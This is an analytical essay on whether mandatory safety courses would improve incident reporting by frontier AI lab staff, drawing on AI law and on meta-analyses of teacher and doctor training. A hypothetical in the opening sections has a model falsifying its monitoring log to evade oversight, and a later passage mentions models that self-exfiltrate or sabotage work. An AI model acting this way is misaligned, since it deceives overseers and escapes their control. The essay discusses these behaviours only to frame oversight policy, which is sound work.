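# Would compulsory safety training for AI lab staff change what they do?

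## What a training mandate would require, and how a course could change behaviour

A training mandate is a rule, set by a government or an employer, that staff must complete a course. A safety training mandate for AI labs would require engineers and researchers at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to take courses on the risks of what they build. Doctors, teachers, lawyers and pilots in many countries already have to keep taking courses long after they qualify, and most office workers take a yearly module on data security or conduct. Training for people who are already qualified and working is called continuing professional development (CPD) or continuing professional education.

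The two kinds of staff conduct that matter most here are incident reporting and release decisions. In an incident report, a staff member tells someone inside the company or a regulator that something unsafe happened or nearly happened. A release decision is the choice to deploy, delay, restrict or withhold a model.

A course might help because the rules on AI incidents are new and complicated. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff from the evaluation group METR, lists six categories of incident under Californian and EU rules alone, with five reporting windows that range from 24 hours to 15 days. An engineer who has never heard of the categories is unlikely to sort events into them. But a course might also change very little. People who train frontier models often know more about how those models fail than the people who write the course, and they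 may keep quiet because of a launch date, a manager or a share grant, which a course would not remove.

The record of other professions does not settle the matter either. A 2019 review by the Campbell Collaboration, a network that compiles research on social policy, found that continuing professional development (CPD) for teachers had no clear effect on pupils' results but led to some improvement in how teachers taught. People often cite the review as evidence that CPD does little, but a course can change how people work without changing what the work achieves.

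### The steps between a rule and a safer outcome

Suppose an engineer checks an overnight job and finds that a model has falsified part of the log staff use to monitor it, in a run that wasn't designed to provoke this. Under California's frontier AI law, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), it is a "critical safety incident" when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test built to elicit this and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A compulsory course would make a difference that night only if eight conditions were met.

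| Step | In this case | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone makes the rule | A legislature or the company makes the course compulsory for this engineer's job | The text of the rule |
| Staff attend | She opens the course and reaches the end | A completion record |
| They pay attention | She reads the pages instead of clicking through them while code compiles | An observer, or time spent on each page |
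| They learn | She can tell a reportable event from an ordinary bug | A test at the end of the course |
| They remember | She can still tell the difference eight months later | The same test, unannounced, eight months later |
| They have the chance and the authority to act | She can see the log, a reporting channel exists, and she may use it without her manager's leave | Access rules, reporting policy, interviews with staff |
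| They act | She files the report | Reports filed, set against a known number of events |
| The act matters | Somebody reads the report and stops the run or repairs the monitoring | Records of what followed and, in the long run, fewer accidents |

A course can do fairly well at every step and still disappoint overall, because the losses compound. For example, with invented numbers, if nine in ten cases get through each of the seven steps after the rule, about 48 per cent get through all seven (0.9 to the seventh power). If eight in ten get through each step, the figure is 21 per cent. Some engineers would also have filed a useful report without the course, so those reports don't count towards its effect. If 48 in a hundred engineers file one after training, and 30 would have done so anyway, the course adds 18 reports per hundred engineers.

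A completion record is evidence of attendance, but not of anything further down the table. For an online module it may be even weaker evidence, since it shows only that someone logged in under the engineer's name and reached the last page. Employers and inspectors still like completion records because they cost almost nothing, are available the same day, and can be checked by an auditor.

The course can directly affect attention, learning and memory. Chance and authority depend on how the company organises itself, including who sees the test results, who may halt a run, and whether the person who complained last year still works there. A course might still affect willingness to act, though less directly. Staff who have all sat the same session know that their colleagues know the rule too, so a report may look less like disloyalty. Managers who teach the session themselves put their authority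 behind it. A company can also more easily hold people to a rule it has taught them. All of this depends on staff believing that management means what the course teaches. A module that everybody clicks through in ten minutes, with their manager's blessing, could well convince them that management doesn't mean it.

The usual vocabulary for sorting evidence of this kind comes from Donald Kirkpatrick, an American management scholar who proposed four levels of training evaluation in 1959:

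- reaction, meaning whether people liked the course and thought it useful;
- learning, meaning what they know or can do at the end of it;
- behaviour, meaning what they do differently at work;
- results, meaning what the organisation gets out of it, such as fewer injuries.

Transfer means using something learned in a course at work, and it appears at the level of behaviour. Measures of behaviour are practice outcomes, while measures of results, such as pupils' grades, patients' health or accidents, are final outcomes. Course completion is not a measure of any level, including reaction.

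A good score at one of the four levels may not predict a good score at the next, as the psychologists George Alliger and Elizabeth Janak argued in 1989. People can enjoy a course and learn nothing from it, or learn something they never get to use at work. The new laws on frontier AI are concerned with catastrophes in which a single incident causes more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Nobody can judge a course at the top level by counting such catastrophes, so the useful evidence has to come from behaviour.

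### How researchers state the size of an effect

Studies of training use a few standard measures, and the same result can look large in one of them and small in another.

The standardised mean difference (SMD) is the gap between two groups' averages, divided by the spread of individual scores. If untrained engineers average 60 points on a test of incident rules, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10, and trained engineers average 64.5, the SMD is 4.5 divided by 10, or 0.45. That gain would move an average person from the 50th percentile of the untrained group to about the 67th, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. If the trained engineers average 60.4 instead, the SMD is 0.04 and the same person moves to about the 52nd percentile, a change no manager would notice. Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare tests that use different scales, but the SMD doesn't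 show what those tests measured. An SMD of 0.45 on a quiz taken straight after the course is a very different achievement from 0.45 on observed conduct six months later.

Many of the outcomes that matter are yes-or-no. Suppose 200 trained and 200 untrained engineers each face one staged problem they should report, and 92 of the trained (46 per cent) and 80 of the untrained (40 per cent) do. The risk difference, which is the difference in the share of people who report, is 6 percentage points, so the company would have to train about 17 people to get one more report.

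The relative risk (RR) divides one rate by the other, so here it is 46 over 40, or 1.15. An RR of 1 means no difference. When the outcome is bad, an RR below 1 is an improvement. For example, if trained crews have 8 accidents per thousand shifts and untrained crews have 10, the RR is 0.8. Relative figures need care when the starting rate is low. A course that raises reporting from 1 per cent to 2 per cent has an RR of 2, but 98 per cent of events still go unreported.

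These numbers mean little without their confidence intervals (CIs). A CI is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, usually set at the 95 per cent level. With 200 engineers in each group, the 6-point gain has an interval of roughly minus 4 to plus 16 points, so the course may have helped a good deal or done slight harm. With 2,000 in each group, the interval narrows to about 3 to 9 points, and a modest benefit is fairly secure. When researchers report "no clear effect", they usually mean that the interval includes zero (or 1, for a relative risk). That is a weaker claim than "the course does not work", and much of the disagreement over CPD comes from confusing the two.

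### What the law makes developers teach

As of December 2026, no AI law in the European Union, California or New York requires frontier developers to give their engineers a safety course, though several rules come close.

The broadest is the AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the EU's AI Act. It covers providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use AI systems professionally. From February 2025, both had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. EU legislators softened the duty in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026. The new Article 4 in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires companies to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but not to guarantee any particular level in any individual. The recital explaining the change cites complaints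 that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company, and data on the burden for smaller ones. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), a note from a German platform for AI courses, welcomed the outcome, chiefly because the article was kept.

In Kirkpatrick's terms, the old duty aimed at learning, so a company could fail it if its staff did not know enough. The new duty requires effort, and a company that offers a reasonable course has probably met it even if nobody learns anything. The standard may become firmer again in practice, because the European Commission must publish practical examples of compliance and a board of national representatives must set common objectives.

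Article 4's literacy duty only partly covers frontier engineers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the whole Act, includes Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development on models before they reach the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act therefore mostly doesn't apply to an engineer's work training an unreleased model. If she uses the company's existing chatbot to write her code, the company is arguably a deployer and she is staff who operate an AI system on its behalf, so the literacy duty applies more clearly to her use of the chatbot than to her work on the unreleased model.

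The EU also has guidance for frontier developers that includes a training item. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how makers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their obligations under the Act. Signing is voluntary. Kodama and Chen report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the chapter, while Meta declined and must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

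Signatories promise in Measure 8.3 to promote "a healthy risk culture". The measure gives example indicators of this, and courses are not among them. They include leaders who explain the company's safety framework to staff, room to challenge decisions about risk, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, a yearly notice of the whistleblower policy and an absence of retaliation. A good course might bring about two other indicators on the list, at the levels of learning and behaviour. Anonymous surveys should find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework. Staff should also be using the internal reporting channels, and the company should be acting properly on what they report. A signatory may achieve these results in any way it likes. That seems a better design than counting course completions, although the indicators are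 only examples and so are not strongly binding.

The training requirement is in the security appendix of the Commission's Code. Signatories are to provide "training on recognising and reporting insider threats". This is narrower than safety training, but the Code's insider threats include models that copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work, so a course could also cover the engineer with the falsified log. The appendix also lists "periodic personnel integrity testing" as a check on the insider-threat measures, which would test staff conduct rather than course attendance. Elsewhere, the Code relies on hiring people who already know the subject. Suitable qualifications for model evaluators include a doctorate, a published evaluation method or three years' relevant work. Under the Code, management is to give people responsible for managing risk "access to information and knowledge",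 along with staff, money and computing power, but it is unclear whether that includes a course.

American law has less on the subject. California requires employers with five or more staff to give supervisors two hours of harassment-prevention training every two years, and everyone else one hour. SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025, has no similar requirement for AI safety training. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing their approach to ten topics, which include risk thresholds, cybersecurity, outside assessment and "internal governance practices", but not staff training.

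Californian developers must give a clear notice of the law's whistleblower protections to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer can post the notice at the workplace and ensure that new and remote staff get an equivalent, or it can send each of these employees a written notice once a year and ensure that they acknowledge it. Like a training completion record, an acknowledged notice shows only that the employee received the material. The law may never require a developer to notify an engineer who builds models but has no assigned responsibility for risk.

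SB 53 could also make courses compulsory indirectly. A large developer must comply with its own published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to a million dollars for each violation. If a company's framework says that every engineer will take a yearly course on incident reporting, that course becomes a legal obligation. But the company chooses what to commit to, and a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise as little as possible because it could be penalized for breaking any specific commitment.

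Despite its title, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates no duty to train anyone. It closely follows California's list of topics, requires more detail in the framework and makes it binding in the same way, with penalties of up to three million dollars for repeat violations. It is weaker than SB 53 on informing staff, because legislators cut a section of the original Act that protected employees who raise concerns, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) recounts. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may make rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements. The office might be able to require figures on training, but a duty to hold the training would be harder to fit within its powers.

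Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as largely modelled on the other two states' laws, but with independent safety audits added. The firm's outline of the law's duties covers disclosure, incident reports, audits and protected channels for employees, but does not mention courses.

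The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026. The bill went to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Section 4(a) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists what a large developer's framework must contain. Like the state laws, it requires "internal governance practices" but doesn't specify training. Two features would make a training mandate easier to add to this bill than to the state laws. An official in the Department of Commerce would write minimum requirements for the frameworks, covering at least the list in section 4(a), and could presumably name training as one of the governance practices. Large developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow their frameworks, so an outsider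 would check whether a promised course took place, probably by asking for the completion records.

### Voluntary standards and company courses

The plainest statement that AI staff should receive training is in the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published it in January 2023. Under item Govern 2.2, an organisation's personnel and partners receive training in AI risk management so that they can carry out their duties in line with its policies and agreements. The item covers far more people than the EU's insider-threat training and ties the training to each person's job, but it doesn't specify hours, a syllabus or a test.

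Govern 2.2 could gain some legal force through state law. Large developers in California must describe how they approach building national standards into their frameworks, and New York's law has a similar clause. A developer that adopts the NIST framework in full and commits to following it has arguably promised to train its staff, and would have to do so. But a developer could also satisfy the statute by describing a looser approach, which would commit it to much less.

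Material for such a course already exists. Kodama and Chen cover reporting deadlines, the resources evaluators should have, the channels for raising a concern and the protections for people who raise one. They also advise staff to see a lawyer before taking a disclosure outside the company. A conscientious engineer could read the guide in a lunch break, but no rule requires it, so any requirement is left to employers.

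Microsoft is the clearest public example. It makes all employees take a yearly course on its standards of business conduct, which includes material on responsible AI. Microsoft reported in its 2024 *Responsible AI Transparency Report* that 99 per cent of employees had completed the course as of the end of 2023. The company has more than 200,000 employees, so a large technology firm can get practically everyone to finish compulsory training, which removes one worry about mandates. But completion is only the second of the eight steps. A useless course would reach the same rate as an excellent one if the reminders kept coming, so the figure doesn't help Microsoft's managers tell which they have.

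## The 2019 Campbell review of training for teachers and welfare workers

Researchers who study teacher training have measured more than whether teachers complete their courses. They have sent observers into classrooms to score lessons and have tested the pupils afterwards. Filges, Torgerson and colleagues (2019) reviewed the more rigorous experiments of this kind for the Campbell Collaboration in *Effectiveness of continuing professional development training of welfare professionals on outcomes*.

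The reviewers looked for studies of teachers, social workers, psychologists and police officers who work with children. They screened 5,146 records from searches that ended in December 2018 and kept 51 studies, all of schoolteachers or preschool staff. They excluded three social welfare studies in the last round of screening. The review therefore has results only for teaching, although its title also mentions welfare professionals.

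Of the 51 studies, 38 concerned language and literacy, 12 concerned children's social and emotional development, and one tested a way to reduce teachers' stress. Forty-eight were randomised trials. Filges and colleagues could use 26 of the 51 in their meta-analyses, which average the results of several studies and give more weight to the more precise ones.

A typical training programme lasted about a school year and combined workshops with a coach who watched or filmed the teacher's lessons and gave feedback.

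### Pupils' results and observed teaching

The table gives the main pooled results, and a positive figure always means the trained group did better. ELLCO and CLASS are scoring schemes for observers who sit in on lessons. ELLCO covers the teaching of language and literacy, and CLASS covers how a teacher treats, organises and instructs the class.

| Outcome | Kind of outcome | Studies | SMD | 95% CI |
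|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils' academic results, language and literacy courses | Final | 13 | 0.04 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Pupils' academic results, social and emotional courses | Final | 4 | 0.05 | −0.07 to 0.16 |
| Pupils' social competence | Final | 2 | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.24 |
| Pupils' social and emotional skills | Final | 2 | 0.22 | 0.08 to 0.37 |
| Language and literacy teaching (ELLCO) | Practice | 3 | 0.45 | 0.16 to 0.74 |
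| Emotional support (CLASS) | Practice | 3 | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.49 |
| Classroom organisation (CLASS) | Practice | 3 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.43 |
| Instructional support (CLASS) | Practice | 3 | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.39 |
| Positive climate (CLASS) | Practice | 2 | 0.61 | 0.08 to 1.14 |
| Behaviour management (CLASS) | Practice | 2 | 0.30 | −0.14 to 0.73 |
| Negative climate (CLASS) | Practice | 2 | 0.18 | −0.73 to 1.08 |

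The review's plain-language summary has the heading "Little evidence of the effectiveness of continuing professional development", which mainly describes the first two rows. All seven practice outcomes favour the trained teachers, and five of the seven intervals exclude zero. One of those five, instructional support, loses statistical significance after a correction for grouping by school. Teachers in the same school tend to resemble one another, so they provide less independent information than the same number of teachers from different schools.

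Filges and colleagues draw no conclusion about teaching practice, because no measure was used in more than three studies. Their caution is reasonable, but the direction of the results is fairly consistent, so it is more likely than not that these courses changed how people taught.

The two gains in pupils' social skills deserve less trust than their intervals suggest. The children's teachers gave the scores, and they were presumably the same ones who had just taken the course. A teacher who has spent a year learning to see the good in a disruptive child may rate that child more kindly even if the child's behaviour hasn't changed.

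### No evidence of an effect and evidence of no effect

When a confidence interval includes zero, a narrow interval is evidence that the course does little, but a very wide one means the study would have missed even a large effect.

The result for negative climate, for example, comes from a study too small to be informative. Its interval runs from −0.73 to 1.08, so the training could have moved an average teacher anywhere from the 23rd to the 86th percentile of the untrained group. The result doesn't prove that training fails or, despite the positive average, that it works.

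The literacy result is much more informative, because even at the top of its interval, 0.10, an average pupil would move only from the 50th percentile to the 54th. The 13 studies therefore rule out a large gain in pupils' results, at least by the end of the course, but not a small one.

Such a small gain may well exist. In *(When) do teacher professional development interventions improve student achievement?* (2025), Visscher, Dmoshinskaia and colleagues pooled 128 studies and found an average effect on pupils of 0.09, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.11. That average lies inside the interval Filges and colleagues had found six years earlier, so the two reviews are compatible, although their results are described differently. The Campbell summary says "there seems to be no effect", while Visscher and colleagues call their result medium-sized, using thresholds for education research that count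 0.05 as medium and 0.20 as large. Visscher and colleagues had far more studies, so they could distinguish a small effect from none.

Visscher and colleagues also report a prediction interval of −0.15 to 0.32, the range where the effects of most comparable programmes should fall. A confidence interval concerns only the average effect. Some courses probably did mild harm and others did a lot of good, so the average of 0.09 is a poor guide to the effect of any particular course.

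David Weston, the head of a British training charity, made a similar complaint about the Campbell headline in *Is there evidence for CPD?* He argued that a lack of good evidence that training has an impact is not good evidence that it has none. Weston admits that his employer's services depend on the assumption that continuing professional development works. He is right about most of the table, but less so about the literacy row, where 13 studies provide fairly good evidence that any immediate effect on pupils is small.

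### Comparison groups, exclusions and compulsion

Weston also pointed out that the control-group teachers had training too, which matters more for a mandate. In 25 of the 33 language and literacy trials they carried on with whatever their school usually provided, in three they waited for the new course, and in five they took a course with a different focus. The SMDs therefore measure what a new course adds to ordinary training, and the effect of training as a whole could be much larger than 0.04. The trials can't show how much larger, since hardly anyone would agree to run a school system without staff training for an experiment.

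Filges and colleagues scored each study from 1 to 5 on several possible sources of bias, and they did not pool any study that scored a 5 on even one. This rule excluded sixteen of the language and literacy studies and the one study on stress. In three of the excluded trials, only one school or centre served as the control, so any peculiarity of that site would have looked like an effect of the course. In another, the schools that were randomly assigned the training then chose which of their teachers would take it. None of the studies that passed had a low risk of bias on every count.

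They also refused to rely on tests written by a study's own researchers, or on teachers' accounts of themselves. This can make a large difference. Visscher and colleagues cite a review of tutoring software in which the average effect fell from 0.65 to 0.10 when other researchers removed the studies that used tests written by their own researchers. A company that writes both a safety course and its final quiz should expect the scores to overstate the course's effect.

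Reviews with looser rules have found larger effects. A 2018 review of coaching for teachers, by Matthew Kraft, David Blazar and Dylan Hogan, found effects of 0.49 on teaching and 0.18 on pupils' results. Sixteen of its 60 studies also appear in the Campbell review, and Filges and colleagues judged five of those too biased to pool. But under strict rules, the result can depend on which flaws reviewers exclude studies for. When Filges and colleagues dropped the literacy studies with the weakest blinding (where people who knew who had been trained could have influenced the results), the average effect on pupils rose to 0.13 and the interval no longer included zero, though only four studies remained. When they dropped those with serious or unclear problems of other kinds, the average fell to 0.01.

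Nearly all the measurements were also taken at about the end of the course. A teacher may need another year to become good at a new method, and by then she has a new class. The US Government Accountability Office's *K-12 Education* (2026) describes a similar delay in a federal trial of support for new American teachers. Pupils' scores did not improve in the first two years. They rose in the third, but only in schools where teachers had received two years of support.

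The Campbell review contains an argument about compulsion but no data on it. Filges and colleagues cite a 2016 review by the education researcher Mary Kennedy for the view that compulsory assignment "may not have much effect on learning", because teachers must want to learn and to change how they work. They add that a school forced into a programme may not give it much support. *A Meta-Analysis of the Experimental Evidence Linking Mathematics and Science Professional Development* (Lynch, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) reports Kennedy's finding that programmes with voluntary enrolment tended to do better. But Kennedy was comparing different programmes, and the voluntary ones may have been better courses or attracted keener teachers. Her finding is weaker evidence than the experience of professions that made education compulsory, though it does suggest caution about applying results from trials,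 which schools generally sign up for, to people who would never have signed up.

### What later reviews add about courses that work

The Campbell review had too few studies to explain why teaching improved more than pupils' results did. Lynch and colleagues examined this question in 46 randomised experiments on training for mathematics and science teachers that measured both the teachers and their pupils. Christina Claiborne's summary of the 2025 version of their paper gives average gains of 0.52 for teachers' knowledge and 0.49 for their classroom teaching. Pupils' results tended to improve more in programmes that improved teaching more, but not in those that produced larger gains in teachers' knowledge.

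According to the same summary, an improvement of one standard deviation in teaching was associated with a gain of 0.24 in pupils' results. The Campbell gains on the three broad CLASS scales average about 0.25. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain for pupils of 0.06, well inside the Campbell interval of −0.01 to 0.10. This calculation is rough, because the 0.24 comes from comparing programmes and may not be a causal effect, but it shows that a course could improve teaching noticeably and still appear to have failed when judged by exam results.

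Differences between teachers account for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in pupils' achievement, according to research that Visscher and colleagues cite. One standard deviation in teachers' effectiveness therefore corresponds to about 0.32 to 0.39 standard deviations in pupils' achievement (the square roots of 0.10 and 0.15). If a course made every teacher a quarter of a standard deviation more effective, which would be a good result, pupils would gain only 0.08 to 0.10 standard deviations, because family, earlier schooling and ability would still account for most of the differences in their scores.

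Effects also shrink from one step to the next in other kinds of training, including courses for doctors. Johanna Donath and colleagues reviewed training on teaching children with special needs in ordinary classes. They found an effect of 0.93 on teachers' knowledge, 0.49 on their skills and 0.23 on their beliefs. The decline isn't perfectly regular, since pupils' behaviour improved by 0.37, but the training changed teachers' knowledge much more than their beliefs.

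Researchers agree less about what a good course contains. For years many of them accepted a list of desirable features: enough hours, a focus on subject matter, active learning, colleagues who attend together, and a fit with the rest of the teacher's work. GAO examined five federal randomised trials of programmes with nearly all these features, and three found no effect on test scores. It also compared five meta-analyses, which all found that training raised pupils' scores on average, but their findings on coaching, collaboration and a focus on subject matter conflicted.

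None of the four meta-analyses that looked at hours found that longer courses did more for pupils. They may show that forty hours are no better than twenty, but they provide no evidence about twenty-minute modules, so a company shouldn't use them to justify choosing the shortest one on offer. One of the reviews excluded courses under twelve weeks, and another excluded those under three hours.

Sims, Fletcher-Wood and colleagues, in *Effective teacher professional development*, asked what a course must do for teachers rather than what features it should have. They proposed that it must give teachers an insight, motivate them to act on it, teach them a technique and help them make it a habit. A course that skips one of these should fail in a predictable way. For example, teachers who gain insight and motivation but no technique will want to change but not know how. Victoria Cook, of Britain's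 Chartered College of Teaching, describes the theory as a response to critics who thought earlier studies had never separated the parts of a programme that made it work from everything else in it. Sims and colleagues tested the theory on 104 randomised trials and found what they call "qualified support". Visscher and colleagues found, also tentatively, that programmes seemed to do better when they combined more of four supports: clear standards, coaching, cooperation and teachers' monitoring of their own progress.

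Popova, Evans and colleagues examined 139 government-funded training programmes for teachers in 14 countries. Most gave teachers fewer incentives to take part, fewer chances to practise and less follow-up in the classroom than programmes that had worked in studies. A legislature that cites the best trials when it makes training compulsory may well get training more like these 139 programmes.

For office work, the nearest equivalent to the Campbell review is Government Skills' *Effective Professional Development Design in a Civil Service Context* (2025), which the UK government's civil service training body commissioned. It covers 27 experimental and quasi-experimental papers on jobs like those in the civil service, including tax staff, project managers, probation officers and call centre workers. Training had a positive effect in 15 of 16 independent studies. If training did nothing and each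 study were equally likely to come out either way, there would be about a 1 in 3,900 chance that at least 15 of 16 would be positive. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, although researchers may have left disappointing studies unpublished.

The reviewers counted only the direction of each effect, because the studies were too varied to pool. A trivial improvement therefore counted as much as a large one. Most of the clear gains were in skills, often on assessments close to what the course had taught. Only six studies measured work performance or productivity, and one of them found a statistically significant gain. Government Skills nonetheless describes the evidence as strong for skills and, "to a lesser extent", for performance. One significant result in six studies is weak support for the claim about performance, though the other five may have been too small to detect a modest gain.

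These courses commonly used rehearsal, instruction and feedback. There was no clear pattern in the number of hours or in whether teaching was online or face-to-face. All the studies with significant results combined several kinds of training, but so did most of the others, so this is only weak evidence that combining them helps.

### How far the results reach AI engineers

As trainees, teachers and AI engineers are fairly similar, since both make many decisions with no manager in the room and are short of time. One American teacher told GAO that sessions everyone in the building must attend are not useful, because they often suit only one subject or age group. Staff at an AI company would probably make the same complaint about a single safety module for both the people who train models and the people who sell them.

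The null result for pupils is still little evidence about incident reports, because the trained person files those reports. For reporting, the course has worked if an engineer recognises a reportable event and files the form, and nobody else has to learn anything. Pupils' results correspond to a later stage, such as whether reports lead to fewer accidents. Reporting is better compared with observed teaching, where the Campbell results are mostly positive, and with the performance measures in the civil service review, where the results are mostly unclear.

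Reporting may even be easier to teach than good teaching, because the categories of incident and their deadlines fit on a page, while managing a discussion among thirty children takes months of practice. Knowledge alone did little for pupils in the mathematics and science trials, but it may do more for engineers who don't know the rule. The gain could also be larger than any in the table, because control teachers usually had some training already, while engineers at a company with no course on incidents would have had none.

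Other differences, though, suggest that training would change engineers' behavior less than teachers'. A teacher can try a new way of asking questions dozens of times a week and see at once how the class responds, while an engineer might meet one reportable event in a year, long after the course. Explaining things more clearly also carries very little risk for a teacher, but an engineer who files a report may delay a launch that her colleagues have worked on for months. Finally, the teachers knew that an observer was scoring them, so their scores show how well they could teach while watched. An engineer usually decides alone whether to report a strange log.

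The amount of training may be the largest difference. The gains in observed teaching came mostly from programmes that lasted months and included a coach. Nothing in the Campbell review suggests that a yearly online module would produce similar gains. An AI company that wanted them would probably have to pay for someone to watch engineers handle realistic incidents and tell them what they missed. Release decisions are even less like anything in these trials, because a few senior people make them together under commercial pressure, whereas the teachers were learning to run their own classrooms.

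## The 2021 Cochrane review of courses for doctors and other health workers

Researchers can study whether a course changes particular decisions more closely in medicine than in teaching, because medical records show what doctors prescribed, which tests they ordered and whom they referred. The largest collection of trials on the subject is in *Continuing education meetings and workshops*, a 2021 review from Cochrane, an international network that compiles research on health care. Louise Forsetlund, of Norway's public health institute, and seven co-authors included 215 randomised trials with more than 28,000 health professionals, most of them doctors. Most of the trials took place in North America or Europe. The team last searched for trials in November 2016.

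The courses were lectures, seminars, workshops and conferences. *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (Forsetlund, Bjørndal and colleagues, 2009), an earlier edition of the review, covered 81 trials and classed the teaching in 54 of them as "non-intensive", which mostly meant short or one-off events. A company safety course is therefore more like these courses than like the year-long coaching programmes for teachers. The control groups in the main comparison had no new course, and the 2009 edition excluded trials that only tested what people knew. The results concern whether people act, which is one of the eight steps between a rule and a safer outcome.

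### The average effect and the spread around it

The main measure is compliance with desired practice, meaning the share of cases in which health workers did what the course recommended. The reviewers adjusted for each group's starting level. In an invented example, trained doctors go from 40 to 52 per cent compliance and untrained doctors from 42 to 46. The trained group starts 2 points behind and ends 6 points ahead, so the adjusted risk difference is 8 points.

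| Outcome, courses against no intervention | Comparisons | Mean | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with desired practice (percentage points) | 65 | 6.79 | 4.00 | 0.29 to 13.00 |
| Patients' outcomes (percentage points) | 15 | 3.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 4.00 |
| Practice measured on a scale (% change relative to controls) | 28 | 44.36 | 20.00 | 6.00 to 65.00 |
| Patients' outcomes measured on a scale (% change relative to controls) | 28 | 8.35 | 2.00 | −1.00 to 21.00 |

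The last two rows give relative changes in outcomes such as the number of tests a doctor orders, so the 44 per cent is not comparable with the 6.79 points.

In every row the mean is well above the median, because a few courses did very well and hardly any did much harm. For example, if ten courses raised compliance by 0, 0, 1, 3, 4, 4, 6, 10, 13 and 27 points, the mean would be 6.8 and the median 4, close to the real figures, and the best course would account for 40 per cent of the total gain. The mean is the right figure for a health ministry that plans to run hundreds of different courses, but the median is more relevant to a company that plans to run one. A gain of 4 points means one more correct action in every 25 cases.

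The interquartile range contains the middle half of the results. A quarter of the comparisons found a gain of 0.29 points or less, which is practically nothing, and a quarter found 13 points or more. If the next course is much like the ones in these trials, it has about a one in four chance of producing no worthwhile gain and about the same chance of making a substantial difference. These odds are rough because part of the spread is chance variation between trials, so the true effects of courses differ somewhat less than the results do. In 2009, Forsetlund and colleagues also found signs that trials with fewer than 100 health workers sometimes overestimate the benefit.

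The confidence interval for the mean, 6.62 to 6.97, is surprisingly narrow for such scattered results. A rough calculation from the interquartile range, which treats the 65 comparisons as a sample of the courses someone might run, puts the average between about 4.5 and 9 points. Courses still help on average, but the size of the benefit is less certain than the narrower interval implies.

The evidence that the courses help patients is weaker. The median gain of 0.10 points means at least half of the comparisons found almost no benefit, and a minority with much better results raised the mean to 3.30. As with teachers and pupils, the training had a smaller effect on patients than on the health workers who took it.

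### Why the reviewers stopped counting

Cochrane will not update the comparison between courses and no intervention again, because the reviewers think more trials are unlikely to change the findings. *Etterutdanning kan bedre helsearbeidernes praksis og pasientenes helse* (Reinar, Forsetlund and Rose, 2021), a Norwegian summary by three of the reviewers, gives the same reason for not searching beyond 2016 before publication.

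The 2009 edition of the review had 81 trials and found a median gain of 6 points in compliance. The 2021 edition added 142 trials and found a median gain of 4 points. Both sets of reviewers called the effect small. The average already includes 65 comparisons, so a few more would barely change it, whatever their results.

But Reinar and colleagues have only moderate certainty in the result. They lowered their rating because most studies had an unclear risk of bias, a problem that more trials of the same kind would often not fix. They did not lower it for the large differences between results, because they had expected those. The 2009 edition did lower its rating for unexplained differences. The 2021 rating is therefore best read as confidence that courses help a little on average, with much less confidence about any one course.

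The decision applies only to trials that compare a course with no intervention. The reviewers still want randomised trials that compare one kind of course with another. There is also little evidence on whether courses work better than other remedies. In six studies, courses raised compliance by about 10 points more than alternatives such as text messages, fees or changes to office systems, but the certainty of this evidence was low. Both such trials in the 2009 edition favoured the alternative. In one, on early detection of cancer, doctors' compliance improved by 8 points less with a course than with help in reorganising the office. In the other, on the choice of anti-inflammatory drugs, it improved by 1.4 points less with a course than with visits from a trained adviser. An AI company choosing between a course and a better reporting tool can't assume that the course would be more effective.

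### Features linked with larger effects

The 2021 reviewers examined 22 features that might explain why some courses did so much better than others. Compliance tended to improve more when:

- few health workers had followed the recommended practice beforehand;
- the behaviour was simple;
- the outcome was important;
- the aim was to do more of something instead of less;
- more of the intended audience attended;
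- the course included feedback, goal-setting, comparison with colleagues or social support.

These are associations across trials. Nobody randomly assigned courses to target simple or complex behaviours, so the better results linked to any feature may be due to something else that came with it. The reviewers also tested the features one at a time, and with 22 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about one would look significant by chance even if none mattered.

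Some of the other associations show how misleading this can be. Compliance tended to improve less when courses included skills training or helped people identify barriers to change. This is probably because course designers add practice when the task is difficult, and compliance improves less on difficult tasks, rather than because practising a skill makes doctors worse at it. Shorter meetings also went with larger effects, perhaps because simple subjects need less time.

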